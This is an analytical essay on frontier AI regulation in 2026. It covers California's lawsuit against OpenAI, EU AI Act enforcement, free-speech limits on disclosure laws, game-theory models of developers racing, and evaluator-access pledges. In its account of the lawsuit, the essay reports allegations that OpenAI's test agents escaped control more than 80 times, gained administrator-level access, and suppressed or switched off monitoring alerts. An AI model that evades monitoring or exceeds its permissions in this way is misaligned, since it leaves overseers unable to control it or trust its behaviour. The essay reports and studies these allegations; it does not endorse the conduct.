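California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The caption does not cite SB 53.

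The state has not made a separate claim under SB 53, and the amount it seeks is consistent with that. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, whereas SB 53 would have allowed up to $1 million. SB 53 could still support the case, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

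A likely reason is that the older laws fit the facts better. State officials had already said that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53's ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers anything a business tells the public that is likely to mislead. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" may not amount to an SB 53 violation, because SB 53 penalises departures from the published compliance framework, and that document contains little about models in testing.

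The state makes its factual claims "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but deliberately removed protections from them that its released products have. It also alleges that, weeks before the intrusion, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In another incident, the state alleges, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

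The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A company that had disclosed less might have given the state less evidence, and other developers could see this as a reason to disclose less.

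#### The eighty losses of control

OpenAI allegedly admitted recently to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The number is hard to interpret without a definition of loss of control and the total number of test runs. It could include agents that opened a forbidden file as well as agents that broke into another company. And 80 losses of control in 1,000 runs would be a far higher failure rate than 80 in 10 million. The state wants these details, but alleges that OpenAI refused to provide them and answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

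Even so, KPBS reports that the figure is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If it is accurate, a government office with subpoena power uncovered more in a few weeks than the evaluators and watchdogs had since July. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services subpoena power.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a policy on disclosing such incidents, in which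 it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't alone, since Anthropic and Meta have both reported intrusions by their own models. That could persuade a judge that the whole industry needs rules. It is a weaker response to the claims that OpenAI misled the public and withheld records, because those depend on OpenAI's own statements and actions. OpenAI's published reports count in its favour, and a court would have to compare them with what the subpoenas required. According to IBTimes UK, no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

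#### What the state could win

The civil penalties could be trivial or very large. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A judge could instead count each misleading statement that reached the public. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

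An injunction might matter more than the money. Bonta has asked for an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, and a judge who grants it could specify how closely the company must monitor its agents and who should check its compliance. No official can impose such terms under SB 53. The suit also gives the state another way to get records, because both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

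The drawback is that a contested case can take years, and OpenAI could replace its models several times before a verdict. The state could settle sooner, but a settlement might keep the evidence private and leave the legal questions open.

### What Europe can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can get answers from them without suing, and its powers grow stronger in stages.

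The Commission begins with a request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. A developer that ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to the same 3% maximum as one that breaks the Act's main rules. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine for one evasive reply could in principle reach $600 million. California alleges that OpenAI gave it evasive replies, and the state's main response was to file a lawsuit.

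If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also start an evaluation after a warning from the Act's independent scientific panel. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

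The Commission has said that companies that have not signed the EU Code may receive more requests for information, because it knows less about how they comply. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

These powers are much better suited to checking a developer's claims than anything in SB 53, but using them well requires staff who can tell when a technical answer is incomplete. The Act also doesn't require the office to announce its requests, so outsiders may never learn how often it asks or what it receives. European law also limits what the office can ask. The Court of Justice held in *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, that the Commission can demand documents and facts but can't make a company admit that it broke the law.

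### Can a state make a developer speak?

American disclosure laws, unlike Europe's, must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. Companies have used it successfully against other Californian transparency laws. In the December 2025 order that set up the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws, President Trump also told officials to look for laws that might violate the amendment by compelling developers to disclose information.

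Courts are most likely to uphold disclosure rules that require only plain facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a business's services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. A model's release date, its languages and the developer's contact details are easily factual and uncontroversial enough to qualify.

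Rules requiring risk assessments are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California reviewed a law that made online businesses report how their products might expose children to harmful material. The court found that requirement probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a summary of "catastrophic risk" is also an opinion on a contested subject, since some experts consider the danger remote.

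California has a good reply. Both laws concerned how companies handled other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns physical dangers such as biological weapons, much as a drug label does. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own methods, so it doesn't make them endorse the state's view of how likely a catastrophe is. Developers could respond that a model's output is speech too. The state seems more likely to win, but the appeals court was not lenient in 2024, and the risk summaries would probably be the first part of SB 53 to be struck down.

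Developers might also object that publication destroys trade secrets. xAI made that claim, along with a compelled-speech argument, when it challenged AB 2013 in December 2025. AB 2013 is a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret objection because it allows developers to redact trade secrets and keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of the public record.

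These doctrines make it legally riskier to require better disclosure. SB 53 leaves companies flexibility in what they write in their frameworks, which makes the frameworks harder to enforce but the law easier to defend, because the state isn't dictating what companies say. If California required every developer to publish its estimate of the probability that its model would cause a catastrophe, the disclosure would be more useful, but the law would be harder to defend in court. The state could reduce the legal risk by having developers send these estimates to a regulator in confidence, though the rule would still compel speech.

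California's suit against OpenAI largely avoids the First Amendment problem, since the amendment doesn't protect a business that misleads its customers. The state is challenging what OpenAI chose to say and how it tested its models, and isn't asking the court to make the company publish a risk assessment. But a company can avoid a deception claim by making no public promises about safety, and only a duty to publish removes that option.

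## How disclosure could change a rival's choices

A company's rivals also read what it publishes about safety. A developer that can see its rivals testing their models properly has less reason to fear that its own testing will leave it behind. Disclosure could therefore make companies more careful even where regulators are weak. Whether it does depends on how much a company gains by rushing and on what it learns about its rivals.

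### The cost of being careful alone

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the underlying problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which they wrote while working at OpenAI. A careful developer spends money on tests and research and may release its model later. If the first company to release a model wins the customers and hires the scarce talent, the delay can cost more than the tests. Makers of most products recover some of these costs because buyers will pay for safety. But few buyers can judge how safe an AI model is, and an accident could hurt many people who never bought it.

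Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would like the whole industry to take fewer risks. Each might slow down if it expected the others to, but slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. The argument assumes that being first is fairly valuable. The researchers admit this may be wrong, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before it commits.

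### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to be careful with their next model or rush it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first developer, taking profit and danger together. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| First developer | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 4 | 1 |
| Rushes | 3 | 2 |

The worst outcome is to be careful while the rival rushes, because the developer loses customers and still has to live with the danger its rival creates. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, the first developer can expect:

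Careful: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

Rushing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Being careful has the higher expected value when 3p + 1 is greater than p + 2, which means when p is above one half. A developer that puts the chance of its rival being careful at 0.4 expects 2.2 from care and 2.4 from rushing, so it rushes. If credible disclosure raises its estimate to 0.7, it expects 3.1 from care and 2.7 from rushing, so it is careful. The disclosure changes the developer's choice by changing what it expects its rival to do, without any fine or payment.

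Raising the estimate that far, from 0.4 to 0.7, takes strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, a careful rival must be 3.5 times as likely as a rushing one to produce that evidence. An audit that every careful developer would pass is strong enough only if at most about 29% of rushing developers would also pass it. A published promise is usually much weaker evidence. If every careful developer and 80% of rushing developers would publish the same framework, reading it raises the estimate from 0.4 to only about 0.45, which is not enough to stop the reader from rushing.

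### When rushing always pays

Now suppose the first company to release a powerful model takes most of the market, so that rushing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3.

Careful: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

Rushing: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2

Rushing now gives a developer exactly 1 more, whatever its rival does. Even a developer certain that its rival will be careful would get 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies rush and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Disclosure alone fails here because better information about the rival doesn't change a developer's best choice.

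An expected penalty for rushing of more than 1 would change the choice. Disclosure still helps in this game by making the regulator more likely to punish rushing. If it raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 20%, the fine has to exceed only 5 instead of 10. But California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the value of leading the market.

Repeated releases partly solve this problem, because developers can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose that if one developer rushes, its rival rushes in every later round. The first developer gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round. Being careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least one third. But if the rival takes four rounds to notice, the chance must be at least 76%, so slow disclosure makes cooperation harder. The threat to rush in response also fails if one company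 can win outright and end the race, and carrying it out means that both companies rush.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma because each cares about its lead over the other, so whoever pauses alone loses ground. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two countries but argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In its model, a country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage. If that advantage is only 0.1, the loser still gets 0.9 and has little reason to gamble on winning.

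A company's incentive to be cautious also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. In the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but the risk it builds up can wipe out its own winnings at the end, so it has a selfish reason for some caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), every company's research adds to a shared disaster risk, so the company that takes the risk bears only part of it. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real AI companies.

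### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to a number in the game.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to be careful | p rises |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot when all are careful | The 4 rises |
| Low exposure | A developer that is careful alone loses little | The 1 rises |
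| Low advantage | A developer gains little by exploiting a careful rival | The 3 or 5 falls |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot when all rush | The 2 falls |

Disclosure mainly affects trust, but changing a payoff can also lead a developer to be careful. If being careful alone were worth 1.5 instead of 1 in the first game, being careful would be the better choice whenever p was above one third. The developer with an estimate of 0.4 would then be careful without learning anything new about its rival.

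The researchers suggest four strategies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. Correcting misconceptions may matter more than it seems. The researchers warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. In the game, for example, a developer that keeps hearing that its rivals are reckless will lower its estimate of p and rush, which gives those rivals a reason to rush too.

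### When information makes a race more dangerous

Some information about rivals can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

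Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A low µ means that cutting corners counts for more than skill. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
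| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one with an advantage of 1 or more chooses complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but they win only if their rivals are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge in the first column. Public knowledge is safer in the second column, where teams are less averse to losing and skill matters less. In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

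More competitors usually increase the risk. In the first setting, the risk under full information rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

These results are a reason not to publicise capability, but they don't show that disclosing safety practices is harmful. In the model, each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be. Real developers can misjudge each other, and in the first game, correcting such a mistake changed the developer's choice.

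### Safety practice and technical progress

A developer can disclose how it manages risk without disclosing how close it is to its next breakthrough. For example, it can publish the share of its code changes that a human expert reviews, which mostly shows how it manages risk. METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times is mostly information about progress. After reading it, a competitor might hurry if it had assumed a lower figure, or feel less pressure to hurry if it had assumed a higher one.

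Many safety documents describe both a model's safeguards and its capabilities. A reader can't judge whether safeguards are strong enough without knowing how dangerous the model is, so a system card has to include test scores that rivals will also study. Timing reduces this problem a little, because the card describes a model that customers are about to see anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this timing by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. Keeping California's summaries of internal use confidential also limits what rivals can learn, though it reduces accountability.

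An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see the company's progress but tell the public only whether it follows its safety practices. But what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would also make it harder for them to compare the two.

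### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks already make a company's caution depend on its rivals, as OpenAI's does through its competitor clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post from inside Anthropic, explains that the company's scaling policy had always included a looser warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

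Such clauses can support cooperation, even though they look like loopholes. Suppose a developer in the first game is careful until it sees its rival rush, then quickly rushes too. It ends up with nearly 2 instead of 1, so it risks much less by starting out careful. In the second game, a rival that knows about the clause can also see that it won't be able to keep the 5 it gains by rushing. A promise with such a clause may be easier to believe, because the company has less reason to abandon it under pressure.

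A developer might wrongly decide that a rival has dropped its safeguards, and weaken its own in response. If each of five careful developers had a 10% chance of doing this in a given year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did (the 10% is invented, and the calculation treats their mistakes as independent). The others would then have a real reason to follow. Reliable disclosure of safety practices would reduce these mistakes, but it would not stop a rival that really is reckless. If every developer used its clause to match that rival, all of their safeguards would fall to the rival's level. OpenAI's leadership, which would make the decision, also has a commercial interest in finding that a rival has gone first.

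### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic once promised to be careful even if it had to do so alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance researchers Williams and Freund, describes the commitment to pause in the company's old policy. If a model reached a certain level, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be sure it was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with a more flexible one that had no such pledge.

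Anthropic's explanation closely matches the game. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). Anthropic adds that responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research.

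By that last argument, a lone pause could be bad for the public as well as for Anthropic, so even a company with no interest in profit should avoid one. The argument may be right, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and there is little evidence either way. OpenAI's pauses in August were too short and too limited to test it.

Critics objected mainly to the damage to trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If other developers reason that way, the change lowers their estimate of p and makes them more likely to rush. Anthropic responds that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic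 employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The post's author concedes that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

It isn't clear that the pledge ever influenced a competitor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he had never had any faith in the policy, according to the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post. A rival with the same view would have ignored the pledge while it existed and learned little from its removal.

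The episode also fits both games. In the first, Anthropic could safely restore the pledge once its main rivals had made a similar one that outsiders could verify. In the second, it would need a law to do so safely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved towards the second view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) reports that by June he thought transparency laws were no longer enough and wanted a government agency that could block dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

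Amodei still thinks competition can reward caution. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in it. In the second game, a recruiting advantage worth more than 1 would make care the better choice even without a penalty. However, his evidence is his own hiring experience. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that some candidates may name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more safely. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

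### The pledge that OpenAI matched

In September 2026, one developer's promise of openness led a rival to make the same promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the company followed its safety practices. He called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment.

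The two companies then carried out the promise differently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters report of 15 October carried by CNA, describes Anthropic's terms with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms.

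| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Each assessor gets the models, data and records that OpenAI agrees its project needs |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to the company's Slack messages; limits on which employees assessors can talk to |
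| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, signs of covert subversion, the quality of alignment tests, and the inner workings of models |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but has no veto | Terms vary; Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, while Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

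Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of its August risk report, needs approval to publish.

According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the information a competitor most needs when deciding whether to be careful. METR's reports on Anthropic could change OpenAI's estimate of p, but Anthropic would learn much less about OpenAI's everyday conduct from an assessment of one OpenAI training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

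OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance. These points are fair for a first attempt, but they don't explain why Anthropic could offer METR broader terms a month earlier. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that neither company had provided all the access that "employee-like" implies.

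OpenAI probably had reasons to act besides Anthropic's example. The Hugging Face intrusion had already damaged confidence in OpenAI, and California sued the company on the day it announced the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that leading AI companies had signed in September. Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before that pact, so the pact may explain why OpenAI followed through but can't explain the promise itself.

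OpenAI matched a commitment to let outsiders watch, which is a much smaller concession than a commitment to slow down. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace their progress, but neither company promised to stay below a particular speed if the other did. Amodei's plan leaves common limits on speed to a later step. He says parts of that step are legally difficult and will need government support.

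## Shared standards and information between developers

Three kinds of coordination between AI developers already exist, and none requires a company to promise a rival that it will slow down. All are easier to arrange than a joint limit on the speed of development, which is the hardest kind. Laws can hold every developer to the same minimum standards. A common reporting format can help rivals and customers compare companies' practices. Developers can also warn each other privately about attacks, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

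### A common minimum set by law

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the regimes and proposals it compared: developers adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks of their models and act to reduce them. The American laws also became more alike as they moved through the legislatures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls New York's rapid alignment with California the "Sacramento Effect". CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", because the other bills moved quickly towards the terms of SB 53 after it passed.

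Laws that mirror what companies already do cost companies little to follow, which helps explain how fast these laws have spread. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found substantial overlap between the companies' own frameworks and the EU Code. For a company that already has such a framework, the law mostly makes existing practice harder to abandon.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A duty to publish test results therefore requires more change from the other four, but they could still comply with a superficial assessment because they choose the tests.

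CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum everyone could agree on. Legislators have not agreed to ban the release of models that are too dangerous. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included such a ban, but the final text left it out. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from the public and offered it only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision.

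### One set of documents for several regimes

Because the rules overlap, a developer can write one document and use it in several places. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers both California and Europe. AEI groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that wants a single compliance programme can follow the strictest rule on each point. The table lists those rules, with the deadlines and record-keeping periods from CSIS.

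| Subject | Strictest rule | Rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | EU: includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | The three states: weapons, serious crimes, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Incident reports | New York: 72 hours; EU: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | California and Illinois: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
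| Independent checks | Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028 | California and New York: disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | EU: protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees | California: protects some employees; New York's act: no protection |
| Records | EU: 10 years | Generally the life of the model plus five years |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, a developer discovers an incident that qualifies in all three states and poses no imminent danger. Its report to New York is due by 9 a.m. on 4 March. If that report also answers California's questions, the company can send the same text to California and Illinois, 12 days before their deadline. But all three states then receive an account based on three days of investigation, unless the company updates it.

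Even with a shared document, a company operating in both places needs two lists of covered models and two tests for incidents, because Europe has a lower computing threshold and a broader definition of an incident.

Combining documents for different regimes also carries a legal risk. The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 cited missing risk tiers, including those for manipulation, which the EU Code covers and SB 53 does not. One regulator can thus enforce a promise that a company made to satisfy another. Lawyers may respond by recommending a separate document for each regime, which would make companies' practices harder to compare.

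Developers would have less duplicate reporting to do if governments formally accepted each other's filings. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The provision doesn't cover reports filed in New York or Illinois, so a developer must still file in each state, even when the text is identical.

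### Should one federal standard replace the state laws?

Supporters of a federal standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2026 as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions", according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. In response, the article cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that counted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

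Frontier developers currently face three state laws with nearly identical definitions. Michigan is considering a bill that would add to this patchwork, with quite different thresholds based on how much a developer spends on computing. But the current cost of complying in three states is a weak reason to stop all 50 from legislating.

A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things the states can't. For example, it has classified information about weapons that it can use to test models. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, $100 million a year and put it in charge of disclosure and incident reporting. The center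 could also set up a system of independent auditors. The draft's rules for frontier models closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The draft would also stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Hendrix notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that states would keep their general laws and their authority over models after deployment. Software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, were among those questioning the limits on states. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), the draft would leave much of the existing state law in place, so it would not create a single set of rules.

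There is little disagreement about what a federal law should contain. Wiener told a Washington conference in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that Congress adopt the substance of the three state laws and then override the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Wiener and OpenAI differ over whether a state should be able to go further than Congress.

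A federal ceiling would spare companies future differences between state laws, but it would also freeze rules that even their supporters expect to revise. If Congress had passed the three-year ban in June 2026, California would probably have had to wait until June 2029, several model generations later, to act on Newsom's November recommendation for independent testing throughout development.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a compromise that would let Congress override state law only after the federal framework meets minimum conditions, and only for the functions Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. This seems the soundest of the proposals, because companies would get uniform rules only if the public got a working federal regulator.

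Congress may be moving towards setting minimum rules for AI instead of limiting how strict state laws can be. Trahan's November outline for the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published six principles for AI regulation that would rely on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed the reliance on that agency, whose standards are usually voluntary, but regretted that the outline did nothing about differing state laws.

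### The Hiroshima reports

Two companies can respond to the same legal duty with very different documents, so the information they disclose may not be comparable. The Group of Seven (G7) tried to address this with a voluntary questionnaire, part of the Hiroshima AI Process it launched in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the questionnaire, which follows the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers, so competitors and customers can read them.

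The OECD released the first reports from 20 organisations in April 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants ranged from multinational technology companies to small research and educational institutions.

The best-documented results are inside the organisations. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants say that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, since a company has to find out what it actually does before it can describe it. But the evidence comes from the participants' own accounts, and it doesn't show that anyone made a model safer.

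The OECD acknowledges that the mix of organisations sometimes made their reports hard to compare. Participants also objected strongly to any ranking, arguing that it could punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern about honesty is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But a buyer choosing between two suppliers has to rank them somehow, and will use worse information if the reports don't help.

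More specific questions would make the reports more useful without requiring an official ranking. If two companies both write that they carry out adversarial testing before release, a hospital choosing between their models learns almost nothing. If they had to report how many hours outside experts spent attacking each model, one might report 40 hours and the other 400 (invented figures). The hospital could then ask the first company why it did so little. A company could still pad its hours with easy tests, so someone would have to check a sample of them.

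The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with more structured answers and separate questions for companies that develop models and those that use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta were not on that list, though a company can file a report without pledging. The new version seeks out small and medium-sized businesses, which may spread good habits but does little to help a frontier developer learn how careful its closest rivals are.

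### Warnings that companies share in private

Some information is too dangerous to put in a public questionnaire. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private channel for it. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them:

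- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, including their identities and methods;
- dangerous abilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

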